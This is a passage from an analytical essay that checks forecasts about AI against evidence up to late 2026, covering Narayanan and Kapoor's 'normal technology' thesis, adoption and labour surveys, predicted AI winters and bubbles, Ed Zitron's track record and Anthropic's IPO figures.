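They have also changed how they treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The guide argued that the main obstacles lie outside the technology, so a system could not overcome them by improving its own design. It conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived. By July 2026 the exception had moved into the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity",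 and gave self-improvement as an example. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The new wording is more careful, but a sudden transformation caused by self-improving AI would no longer refute the framework.

The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't show AI is continuous with earlier technologies. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. Narayanan replied that the speed of the change matters. If it takes decades, governments can retrain workers and adjust the law, but if it takes two years, they can do little except prepare for mass unemployment.

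### Many users, few hours

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence in 2025 was a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The implied rise in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to a 25% gain in each hour of use. Even a popular and quite helpful tool can have little effect on the economy if people use it for only a few minutes a day.

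They were less careful with ChatGPT's growth. In their guide, they criticized a popular chart that showed the product reaching 100 million users in two months, and said that a year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million. The criticism was fair, because the chart stopped before the curve flattened. But their own account also stopped too early, since a month after the guide appeared, Altman told OpenAI's developer conference that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

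Their better argument is about what those users do. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as proof that products matter more than raw capability. It also shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to diffusion overnight, without waiting for people to change their habits.

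Surveys of firms and employees measure several different things.

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Census Bureau, older question | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 10% in late 2025 |
| US Census Bureau, newer question | Firms using AI in any business function | 18%, rising to 22% over eight months |
| Gallup | Employees who say their workplace has integrated AI | 38% in late 2025, no higher than the quarter before |
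| PwC | Workers who use generative AI daily | 14%; only 6% use agents daily |
| McKinsey | Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up agents | 40% in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier |

Most of the apparent jump from 10% to 18% came from the Census Bureau's new wording, which also counts firms that use AI only for marketing or accounts. The rise from 18% to 22% is real growth, since the question stayed the same, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). McKinsey's figure is much higher partly because the bureau surveys businesses of all sizes, and most American businesses are small.

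The Gallup result comes from *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, published in The Indian Express in early 2026, which also quotes Altman calling the spread of AI "surprisingly slow". PwC's figures appear in *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, an August 2026 column in Business Standard. Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected numbers like these, but many enthusiasts, including Altman by his own account, would not have.

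The evidence that AI spreads slowly in risky work is good but not uniform. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but much of this was for chores such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Epic's first sepsis model is an exception. "AI as Normal Technology" uses the model's failure as an example of why safety concerns slow diffusion, yet hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outsiders tested it. Safety concerns didn't slow them, perhaps because it came from a company whose records system they already used.

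### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from Project NANDA, a research group at MIT, said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the most quoted number on generative AI in business, and many sceptics repeated it as a finding that 95% of pilot projects had failed.

The evidence could not support such an exact figure. NANDA interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from executives at conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. People who attend AI conferences aren't a random sample of managers, and public announcements rarely include financial results. The group also develops technology for AI agents, and the report recommended agent-like systems that learn from use as the remedy.

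The 95% also includes organisations that never ran a pilot. NANDA reported that 60% of organisations had considered a custom-built tool, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use, so the success rate among those that ran a pilot was 5 / 20 = 25%. General chatbots were more widely used, with about 40% of organisations deploying them. A firm with no profit figure for an AI program also didn't necessarily lose money on it, since few firms can separate the effect of one program from everything else that changed that year.

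Larger surveys support a milder version of the claim. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before, while large firms rapidly expanded their use of agents. A National Bureau of Economic Research survey, as described by The Indian Express, found that 80% of firms saw no effect on productivity or employment. Vinsel would have been right to tell a manager in 2023 that profits were uncertain. But anyone who quoted the 95% as a measured failure rate accepted a striking number without asking where it came from, which he had warned against.

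### Faster coding and few extra releases

AI has changed programming more than any other kind of work, so programming is the hardest test for people who expect AI to have small effects. The first good experiment supported the sceptics' view. In a trial published in July 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

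That result soon became outdated as a guide to current tools. The developers used models from early 2025, on projects they knew unusually well. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, the results pointed towards a gain in speed, but in February 2026 it warned that they were unreliable. Some developers would no longer work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted its help with, so the results probably understated the benefit. The first trial's more lasting lesson is that surveys asking workers how much time AI saves them deserve little trust, since even skilled developers mistook a slowdown for a speed-up.

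Later studies measure what developers produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Narayanan offered Mounk an explanation for this gap. He divides a software engineer's job into three roughly equal parts, which are deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it. Delivery includes checking the code, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility when it breaks. AI has shrunk the coding part and left the other two to people.

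Suppose writing code takes a third of an engineer's time and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180% rise in activity would mean if activity measured speed. The whole job then takes 2/3 + (1/3) / 2.8 = 0.79 of the time it used to, so the engineer can finish 1 / 0.79 = 1.27 times as many projects. That 27% rise is close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since 180% was their highest figure and the division of the job into equal thirds is a rough guess. But the calculation shows that a large gain in one part of a job can produce a modest gain overall. Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only half.

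The limit holds only while deciding and delivering remain slow. Mounk asked why new companies could not organise themselves around AI from the start and hand it those tasks too. Narayanan thinks people will want somebody accountable for the result. That is plausible for a bank's payment system but less so for a simple phone app. If releases begin to catch up with coding activity over the next few years, he will need to revise his account of the work.

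### Jobs, especially for the young

Vinsel thought forecasts of mass job losses deserved no more trust than earlier ones, and so far he has been right about employment as a whole. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no change in earnings or hours up to 2024. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale, found no discernible disruption to the US labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

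Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they agree with the other studies about total employment. If firms stop hiring beginners, employment in that age group can fall considerably before the change is noticeable in the whole workforce. The two earlier studies also end too early to contradict the new figure.

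The cause of the gap is harder to establish, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and interest rates rose at about the time ChatGPT appeared. A convincing test would compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times to see whether each hired fewer beginners after adopting it.

Narayanan told Mounk that the number of employed software engineers was still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before. Total employment can grow even as it falls among beginners. The growth counts strongly against the prediction that engineers would become redundant once machines wrote the code, because at some companies machines now write most of it. But "AI as Normal Technology" includes little about who would lose out from a gradual change. It mentions substantial losses among copywriters and translators, and for a translator who lost her income in two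 years, the change was not gradual.

### Whether a firm lost by waiting

| Claim | Source | Verdict in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pause to plan, with small experiments, would cost a typical firm little | Vinsel, generous reading | Borne out so far |
| Firms that stayed out until 2026 would do no worse than those that plunged in | Vinsel, strict reading | Probably failed for software companies; unproven elsewhere |
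| Transformative effects will take decades | Narayanan and Kapoor | Open |
| Diffusion will stay slow where mistakes are costly | Narayanan and Kapoor | Borne out so far for diagnosis by chatbot, but not for Epic's first sepsis model |
| 2027 will look much like 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Open |
| The effects of AI depend on how people deploy it | Narayanan and Kapoor | Not scorable |

Vinsel's advice was good for an ordinary firm in 2023, such as an insurer or a furniture maker. The tools invented references and changed every few months, and a firm that waited a year could buy better ones and avoid the early mistakes. If early adopters had gained a decisive advantage, more than 37% of firms would probably be reporting some effect on profits by now.

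The history that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on also supports an argument against waiting. Factory owners learned to use electricity by experimenting, so an owner who didn't experiment wasn't learning. If reorganising a firm around AI takes ten years, a firm that starts three years late may finish three years late. Vinsel partly answers this objection by allowing for cheap experiments, but a firm learns much less from trying a chatbot than from redesigning a department. On the other hand, some of what firms learned about the models of 2023 would have been useless by 2026. Settling the question would require following firms that paused and similar firms that didn't, and comparing their costs and profits over several years. Simply comparing adopters with everyone else would be misleading, because well-run firms tend to adopt new software early.

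Software companies had less reason to wait. Still, releases rose 30% without more downloads, which suggests that early adopters have gained less than their programmers may feel they have. But some of METR's volunteers refused to work without AI, so a company that had kept it from its programmers until 2026 would probably have had trouble recruiting.

Vinsel has since accepted some of the evidence he asked for. In November 2026 he published a talk he had given to a conference of historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, and wrote in his introduction that adoption had so far been "totally normal, and boring even". In the talk he said we now know that these tools are useful for historical research. This is consistent with his 2023 advice that managers should make people prove the tools worked. Vinsel also argues that people keep using a technology only if they find it useful, however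 much it is hyped. By that standard, ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users are strong evidence that it is useful. Firms' adoption figures are weaker evidence because, as he points out, managers sometimes force a tool on their staff.

The education writer Audrey Watters (2026), another critic, rejected the label Vinsel borrowed. She published *Refusing "Normal Technology"* four days after he published the talk.

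### Fast people and slow firms

People have taken up AI much faster than organisations have changed. NANDA's report has faults, but it describes this gap well. Only about 40% of the companies it covered had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% of them said they regularly used personal accounts for their jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that companies now release new capabilities to everyone at once, whereas dial-up internet reached people gradually, as prices fell. In their guide, they admit they were wrong to dismiss the feeling of unusual speed as an illusion at first. They still think instant release speeds up diffusion only slightly, because habits and organisations change as slowly as ever.

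The pattern supports the account in "AI as Normal Technology" of where the delays are. "AI as Normal Technology" also suggests that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, which was defensible based on hours of use in 2024 but gets harder to defend as the number of regular users grows. Personal use may also shorten the later stages, since a firm whose employees already know the tools needs to train them less.

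It is much too early to say whether they were right about "decades", because people who expect a sudden transformation often expect a slow start too. *The pause before the gale*, a newsletter from early 2026, describes disruption that arrives slowly and unevenly "and then eventually all at once". It quotes Morgan Stanley's estimate that AI investment would add a little over 0.4 percentage points to American economic growth in 2026–27, including productivity gains. That estimate is as consistent with gradual change as with a sudden transformation later. So far the evidence counts only against forecasts of upheaval within a year or two.

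McKinsey's figures suggest that the evidence could favor one of the two views by the early 2030s. The share of large firms scaling up agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year. At that rate, the remaining 60% would follow in less than five years, though adoption usually slows as it reaches reluctant firms. If nearly every large firm is running agents by then and profits and productivity have still barely moved, AI will be repeating the history of electricity. If profits and productivity rise sharply along with adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor will have described the stages correctly but badly overestimated how long they take.

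## Forecasts of an AI winter and of a bursting bubble

Several critics expected investors to stop funding AI development. Between 2018 and 2020, critics mostly predicted an AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest in the field. After ChatGPT's release, they spoke more often of a bubble, in which investors pay more for companies than future profits can justify, until prices fall.

AI had already been through two slumps, which gave the forecasters some reason to expect another. British funding for AI shrank in the 1970s after the Lighthill Report of 1973, which argued, as Pathmind's *AI winter* explains, that the number of possibilities a program has to search can outgrow any gain in computing power. In the late 1980s personal computers destroyed the market for the expensive machines that ran most AI software, and funders withdrew again, according to *AI Winter Sets In*. In 1984, before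 that second slump, the Scientific American columnist who reported the dispute over Google's breast-cancer study edited an article by the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth, who predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. When the columnist asked him years later how the prediction had held up, Hayes-Roth replied, "You've got a mean streak." Two slumps are too few, though, to show how long a third boom will last.

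### The winter that critics expected by 2020

The best-known forecast of the first wave was *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018), a machine-vision researcher's blog post that drew nearly a quarter of a million views. Piekniewski gave three main reasons. First, leading researchers were losing enthusiasm, and as evidence he counted Andrew Ng's tweets (0.80 a day in 2016, 0.26 in early 2018). Second, driverless cars were failing, most seriously when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Third, deep learning did not scale, since image classifiers had stopped improving much once developers used about a hundred times the computing power of AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom.

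Piekniewski was largely right about cars, at least for the next few years. He was wrong about scaling, partly because his evidence came from a test that programs had nearly solved, where more computing could bring little improvement. He also argued that extra computing was of little use without far more data, and that in practice so much data existed only in simulated games. But the internet held an enormous quantity of text, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3 two years later.

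He gave no date, and compared predicting a winter to predicting a stock market crash. He wrote that a winter was "almost certain" to come "at some point", and "perhaps sooner rather than later". Someone who read in 2018 that a winter was "well on its way" would surely have expected it by the end of 2022.

In October 2018 he reviewed his forecast in a follow-up, *AI winter* (2018). The main research conference had sold out within minutes, but he said this didn't contradict him because hype is "a lagging indicator" of what is really going on. That may be true, but he had used Ng's falling number of tweets as evidence for a winter, so growing enthusiasm should count as evidence against one. He also wrote that Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that learning programs had long failed at, was still unsolved, but three days later he added a note that OpenAI had apparently solved it.

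By early 2020 the idea of a coming AI winter was common enough that the philosopher Floridi (2020), in *AI and Its New Winter*, treated it as settled. He wrote "Now that a new AI winter is coming" and moved on to what people should learn from it. He defined a winter mildly, as a time when technology, business and the media cool down and come to terms with what AI can and cannot do, investments become "more discerning", and journalists find something else to write about. He worried that people would overreact and discard useful tools along with the illusions. He also asked them to treat AI as "a normal technology", five years before Narayanan and Kapoor made the phrase famous. Slashdot's *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?* (2020) summarised a BBC report in which the roboticist Noel Sharkey said he preferred the even milder term "AI autumn", and several researchers agreed with him.

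Jeffrey Funk's claim from the same year was narrower and better supported. He examined 40 start-ups developing AI for health care, finance, transport and other industries. He concluded that many were not "nearly as valuable to society as all the hype would suggest", and that AI was unlikely to disrupt companies, workers or the economy as much as observers had argued. Scientific American, which reported his findings, also quoted Gary Marcus's warning that a new winter "may commence" if the public, governments and investors realised they had been sold an unrealistic picture. Marcus didn't say how likely they were to realise this.

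Investment in AI was still rising when Piekniewski wrote. Venture capitalists doubled theirs between 2017 and 2018, to $40 billion. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, which uses a broader measure, put private investment at about $92 billion in 2022. That was about a quarter less than in 2021 and the first annual fall in a decade, but far above the level of 2018. Researchers published nearly 500,000 papers and other works on AI in 2021, more than twice as many as in 2010. The share of American job advertisements listing AI skills also rose, from 1.7% in 2021 to 1.9% in 2022.

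The fall in 2022 is the closest thing to a winter in these figures. It came when investors were pulling back from technology companies in general, and OpenAI released ChatGPT before the year ended. Piekniewski's forecast therefore failed on any timetable his readers would have accepted. Floridi's failed too, even by his mild definition of a winter. Some investors may have become more discerning in 2022, but journalists kept writing about AI.

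Funk did better because his claim was about value, not funding. The start-ups of 2020 did not transform the economy, and the productivity figures of 2026 are still modest. But his doubts about those companies did not indicate that language models would soon become a much bigger business than any of them. *AI Winter Sets In*, published by an education company that Ng founded, was the better guide for investors. It mentioned that DeepMind had cost Google's parent company $570 million, but found little sign of a winter because AI was already earning significant revenue elsewhere.

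### Bubble warnings after ChatGPT

The second wave began with critics who thought chatbots were a fad. *How Intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (Dingwall, 2023) opens with "Cryptocurrencies are so last year" and ends with "Whatever happened to cryptocurrencies…?" Much of the article, by the sociologist Robert Dingwall, concerns language. He thought computers could produce meaningful talk only in fairly narrow contexts governed by rules. When he asked ChatGPT for his own obituary, it got his year of birth wrong and gave him a degree from Oxford, though he had studied at Cambridge. He also described an industry selling snake oil to naive investors.

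Dingwall clearly hinted that AI would collapse, but never said so. If he meant that AI would fade from public attention within a year or two, he was wrong. He may have meant only that some investors would lose money, but that claim is still unresolved, and almost nobody would have disputed it. Cryptocurrencies were also a poor example of something that goes away, since the price of bitcoin passed $100,000 for the first time about fifteen months after his article.

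Floridi, by now at Yale, made a fuller argument in September 2024. He compared AI with five earlier bubbles: the dot-com and telecoms booms of the late 1990s, Chinese technology shares in 2014 and 2015, cryptocurrencies, and technology shares during the pandemic. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, lists the five features that he found in all of them:

- a disruptive technology that promoters sell as the answer to everything
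- speculation that runs ahead of what the technology can do
- new measures of value in place of profit
- many small investors
- rules that lag behind the market

The new measures for AI included the number of parameters in a model, its benchmark scores, and the "stars" programmers use to bookmark a project. OpenAI was on course to lose perhaps $5 billion that year, while investors valued it at more than $100 billion.

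The method's weakness is that Floridi took his list from booms that had ended badly. Testing how well the five signs predict a crash would also require technologies that showed them and later justified their prices, and he doesn't seem to have looked for any. The signs also don't indicate when a fall will come. Since 2024, they have moved in different directions. Small investors are more involved than before, and Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its November 2026 stock-market listing for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). But investors in that listing could read ordinary revenue figures, so they needed benchmark scores much less.

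Floridi's score depends partly on how firmly he made his forecast. According to online notes on his article *Why the AI Hype is Another Tech Bubble*, he wrote that the AI bubble "will probably follow the same pattern" as other tech bubbles and might bring a new AI winter. A language model helped to prepare these notes, so the exact words are uncertain, but the forecast fits the rest of his argument.

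In the same month, Funk (2024) also compared AI with the early internet on sales, investment, share prices and the effect on people's lives, and called AI "a poor performer" in the ways that mattered. He proposed the sensible rule that long-term forecasts should be consistent with short-term trends. In 2024 the rule supported the sceptics' forecasts, because sales of AI software were small. It no longer does, because Anthropic's revenue has grown about thirteenfold in a year. Funk could reply that such growth can't last, and he may be right, but short-term trends would then be a worse guide to the long term than he thought.

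Several critics said in 2024 that the bubble was already deflating. In *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, Duarte (2024), who runs a British charity for AI literacy, cited disappointing adoption and three months of falling AI shares as signs that it "might be starting to burst". In an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, David Widder and Mar Hicks described harm that would last "even as the generative AI hype bubble slowly deflates". These claims are easier to score than undated forecasts because they describe the present. Spending on AI rose steeply over the next two years, so if a bubble existed in 2024, it was still growing. Bender and Hanna thought late 2024 felt like the height of the bubble, but they warned readers that they had been surprised before.

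In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, the economist Storm (2025) made the boldest of the later claims, that the industry's strategy of adding ever more data, chips and money "must fail" and that the bubble in data centres "will pop". One of the obstacles he named was the size of the planned investment, $5 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Those dates suggest a period for judging him, and he will have been wrong if companies spend most of that money by 2030 and earn a normal return on it.

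Of these critics, only Floridi forecast a collapse twice without attaching a condition, first as a winter and then as a bubble. Marcus warned of a winter in 2018 and 2020 if expectations went unmet, and has since made dozens of claims about a bubble. Funk doubted the value of AI companies in both periods but predicted a fall in prices only in the second. The failure of a first forecast doesn't make the second worthless, but someone who acted on both would have stayed out of the market from 2020, and would need a very large crash to end up better off than someone who ignored them.

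### Ed Zitron and Dan Luu's review

Ed Zitron, who runs a public-relations firm and writes a popular newsletter, has been one of the loudest critics making the financial case against AI. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checked how Zitron's forecasts had turned out.

Luu got the idea from a list of Zitron's failed predictions posted in an online forum for AI enthusiasts. He suspected the list might be biased, so he asked ChatGPT for a selection of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed predictions that ChatGPT seemed to have misread, that no outcome could refute, that were not yet due, or that were almost certain to come true.

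The forum post had mocked Zitron for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had said the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu rightly counted this neither for nor against Zitron, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. Using ChatGPT to select the predictions is harder to defend, because nobody knows what it left out, and it may well have favoured the bold claims that people quote most.

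Luu discusses at length a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Zitron had relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, when most other estimates showed the opposite. Meta's revenue was $165 billion in 2024 and $201 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier. Its operating profit also grew, though by only 10% in that half-year. Google's parent company grew by 15% in 2025 and Microsoft by 17%. These figures show that the companies weren't driven to AI by a lack of other growth, but not that AI itself is profitable, since Meta makes most of its money from advertising.

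The second example is Google's forecast that Gemini, its chatbot, would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron thought this "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named the chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu, crediting a reader named Dennis Snell, adds that if Google really was pushing AI into all its products, as Zitron said, it could have reached almost any number of users it liked. Zitron's two claims therefore contradict each other, and Luu thinks both were wrong. Zitron also said that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion.

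Zitron also made claims about the technology. A forum user called simianwords collected several from 2024, including that generative AI was "reaching the upper limits" of what it could do and that it could only get better "in a linear fashion". Another user defended the second claim, saying that scores on most benchmarks do rise in a straight line. This defense has some merit, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Epoch AI's index rises by a fairly steady number of points each year, while METR's measure of task length keeps doubling. But a technology near its upper limits would be unlikely to improve steadily for two and a half years. According to Luu, Zitron was still saying in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before, and admitted limited improvement only later that year.

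Zitron has also made arithmetic errors. The journalist Timothy B. Lee examined a spreadsheet in which Zitron had tried to reconstruct Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Zitron got $3.6 billion and suspected that the company had been dishonest about its own figures. Lee found that he had left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months as one. Another reader noticed an entry for 30 February. Once Lee corrected the dates, the figures were consistent.

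At some point Zitron changed his approach, writing that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that he would rather describe what the bursting of the bubble would consist of. Luu guesses that he was tired of being wrong. Forecasting conditions instead of dates is reasonable if the conditions are exact enough for someone to notice that they haven't been met, but on Luu's reading most of Zitron's aren't. Luu found few forecasts from after November 2025 that could be checked and had already come due.

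Luu thinks it "almost certain" that the review contains several errors, says that reading so much bad reasoning makes him careless, and would have preferred a team scoring the claims independently. He has already corrected one entry, where he mistook a remark about GPT-4.5 for one about GPT-5. He also intensely dislikes Zitron's work and says so throughout, which is a reason to check his borderline judgements. However, the examples above aren't borderline, and they rest on figures anyone can look up.

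Zitron doesn't seem to have answered Luu directly. When Vanity Fair asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years, according to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*. In the same interview he estimated that language models, without "all of the insane financialization", are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. Anthropic alone took in more than that in the first nine months of 2026. Zitron could say that much of this money comes from start-ups spending investors' cash, and that it will vanish when the cash runs out. He might be partly right, but checking would require knowing what share of Anthropic's sales goes to customers who are losing money, which the company's headline figures don't show.

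### The money by late 2026

Anthropic held its initial public offering on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, ahead of June's offering by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. The prospectus disclosed the kind of figures that outsiders had previously got from leaks. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

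Figures for OpenAI are less certain. Its chief financial officer said that revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that the rate was near $70 billion, but OpenAI did not confirm it. Bloomberg reported that month that the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Standing of the later figure |
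| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September | $2.5 billion (2025) | $33.2 billion (2026) | Company filing |
| OpenAI's revenue, annual rate | Over $20 billion (2025) | Near $70 billion (September 2026) | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's valuation | $852 billion (March 2026) | About $1.4 trillion (September 2026) | Press report of a target, not a completed sale |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $410 billion (2025) | $725 billion (2026) | Company plans from the spring; two firms have since raised theirs |

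The Financial Times compiled the capital spending figures, which Tom's Hardware repeated in 2026. They cover everything these companies build, though AI data centres account for most of the increase.

None of this is profit. OpenAI itself projected that it would keep spending more than it earned, as Luu points out. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes an analyst of share offerings who said that Anthropic's long-term profitability "remains uncertain". Anthropic has also promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and others, which is about 20 years of revenue at the rate of its first nine months (about $44 billion a year). It can keep those promises only if it continues to grow very fast.

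Much of the money also circulates among the same companies. Besides the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing to AI developers. Some of that money will presumably return to them as payment. Anthropic's sales to its own customers are still real, but these ties mean that trouble at one company would spread quickly to the others. Debt would increase that risk. The Korea Times reports that investors have become worried about how much the industry is borrowing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he hopes to use debt at some point.

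Share prices already reflect some doubt among investors. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and closed at $97.17. That valued the company at $1.27 trillion on its existing shares, or $1.75 trillion counting all the shares it may have to issue, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The research firm PitchBook had put the latter figure at $1.42 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that American share indexes were at seven-month lows that day, and the whole market was still trillions of dollars below its peak.

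November's fall doesn't yet count as a burst bubble. Investors ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were available, and companies usually struggle to sell any shares after a crash. A fair standard for a burst bubble would be that AI shares lose half their value, stay down for two years, and cause capital spending to fall. Nothing like that had happened by the end of the month.

| Forecast | Verdict in late 2026 |
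| --- | --- |
| A winter is well on its way (Piekniewski, 2018) | Failed for any period up to 2022; not scorable as "at some point" |
| A new winter is coming (Floridi, 2020) | Failed |
| AI start-ups are worth less to society than the hype suggests (Funk, 2020) | Borne out for those years |
| AI will go the way of cryptocurrencies (Dingwall, 2023) | Failed as a hint that interest would soon fade; otherwise not scorable |
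| The hype bubble is deflating now (Duarte; Widder and Hicks, 2024) | Failed |
| AI will follow the pattern of earlier bubbles (Floridi, 2024) | Open |
| The bubble in data centres will pop (Storm, 2025) | Open |
| Meta is dying; Gemini can't reach 500 million users (Zitron) | Failed |

### What revenue and a crash can each show

A bubble is a matter of price, so the revenue that enthusiasts often point to doesn't rule one out. Suppose that Anthropic keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and that investors eventually value it at 25 times its annual profit, a fairly generous multiple for a mature company. To be worth $1.27 trillion, it would then need an annual profit of about $51 billion ($1.27 trillion / 25) and annual revenue of about $203 billion. That is 4.6 times its average annualized revenue over the first nine months of 2026. Having grown thirteenfold in a year, the company might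 get there. But if revenue only doubled and then stopped growing, the company would be worth about $550 billion, and investors would have lost more than half their money despite sales of almost $90 billion a year.

A product can be popular and useful but still overpriced as an investment, and people inside the industry say so. Thornhill, in *AI’s double bubble trouble*, cites the chairman of OpenAI, who thinks that AI will transform the economy and that it is also in a bubble. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, told Thornhill that "Bubbles are great", because he believes they pay for things that society goes on using.

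The same reasoning limits what critics could claim after a crash. According to *Why the AI boom Is unlike the dot-com boom*, investors lost more than $5 trillion and American unemployment rose from 4% to 6% when the dot-com boom ended in 2000. People who had called internet shares overpriced were right, but those who had concluded that the internet was useless were badly wrong, because the boom had built much of the network that people use today. Luu similarly argues that even if OpenAI and Anthropic lost all their value, the models would still exist and other companies could offer them.

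A crash would therefore support Floridi's second forecast, which was about asset prices and allowed for real but gradual benefits. It would not support Zitron's claims that models had stopped improving, or Dingwall's doubts about what computers can do with language. Nor would a crash alone show that people don't really want these tools. Investors now cover part of the cost of many AI services. If prices rose to the full cost after a crash and most customers left, that would show that the tools had been worth little to them. If most customers stayed, the critics would have been right that the shares were overpriced but wrong that people didn't want the tools.

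### The "hype correction" of 2025

Critics who forecast a winter usually assumed that expectations and investment would fall together. Floridi included this in his definition, and Piekniewski thought that fading enthusiasm among researchers was an early sign of companies losing interest. In 2025, expectations fell but investment did not. MIT Technology Review published a set of articles that year under the title "Hype Correction", its term for the lowering of expectations about AI. According to the Online News Association's *Hype Correction* page, people had begun to doubt whether AI was making life better, and there were "rumblings of a possible bubble". One article was about whether coding tools really made developers more productive, and another was about doubts that AI would replace lawyers.

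This is mostly evidence about what journalists and their readers thought, but it fits surveys of the time, in which few firms reported any effect on profits. Meanwhile, the four largest spenders put $410 billion into new buildings and equipment, then planned 77% more for 2026. Users' disappointment did not stop them, because they were building for what they expected models to do several years later. Some probably also feared falling behind competitors more than wasting money. Unlike most start-ups, they could pay for much of this spending with profits from older businesses.

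Investment may respond later, because companies order data centres and the power to run them years in advance. A loss of confidence in 2025 might not reduce spending until 2027 or 2028. PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year for Anthropic's shares, though mainly because early investors will then be free to sell. Anyone who defends a forecast by citing such a delay should say beforehand how long it can be. Piekniewski called hype a lagging indicator in October 2018, and eight years later the AI winter he predicted has not happened.

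## How enthusiasts and professional forecasters did on the same questions

By late 2026, neither the AI winter nor the crash that critics forecast had come. For readers who ignored the critics, the obvious alternatives were the people who build AI and the people who regularly forecast it. Both groups made claims about driverless cars, work and the abilities of AI systems, often with dates attached.

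### Musk's robotaxis

In 2019 Elon Musk said he was "very confident" that Tesla would have autonomous robotaxis the following year, and that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road", as quoted in Keenable's *From Minsky to Musk, confident short-horizon AI forecasts keep outrunning reality*. Tesla had none by the end of 2020. Even Waymo, the market leader, had 3,871 vehicles when it recalled its whole fleet in 2026, less than 0.4% of the number Musk predicted.

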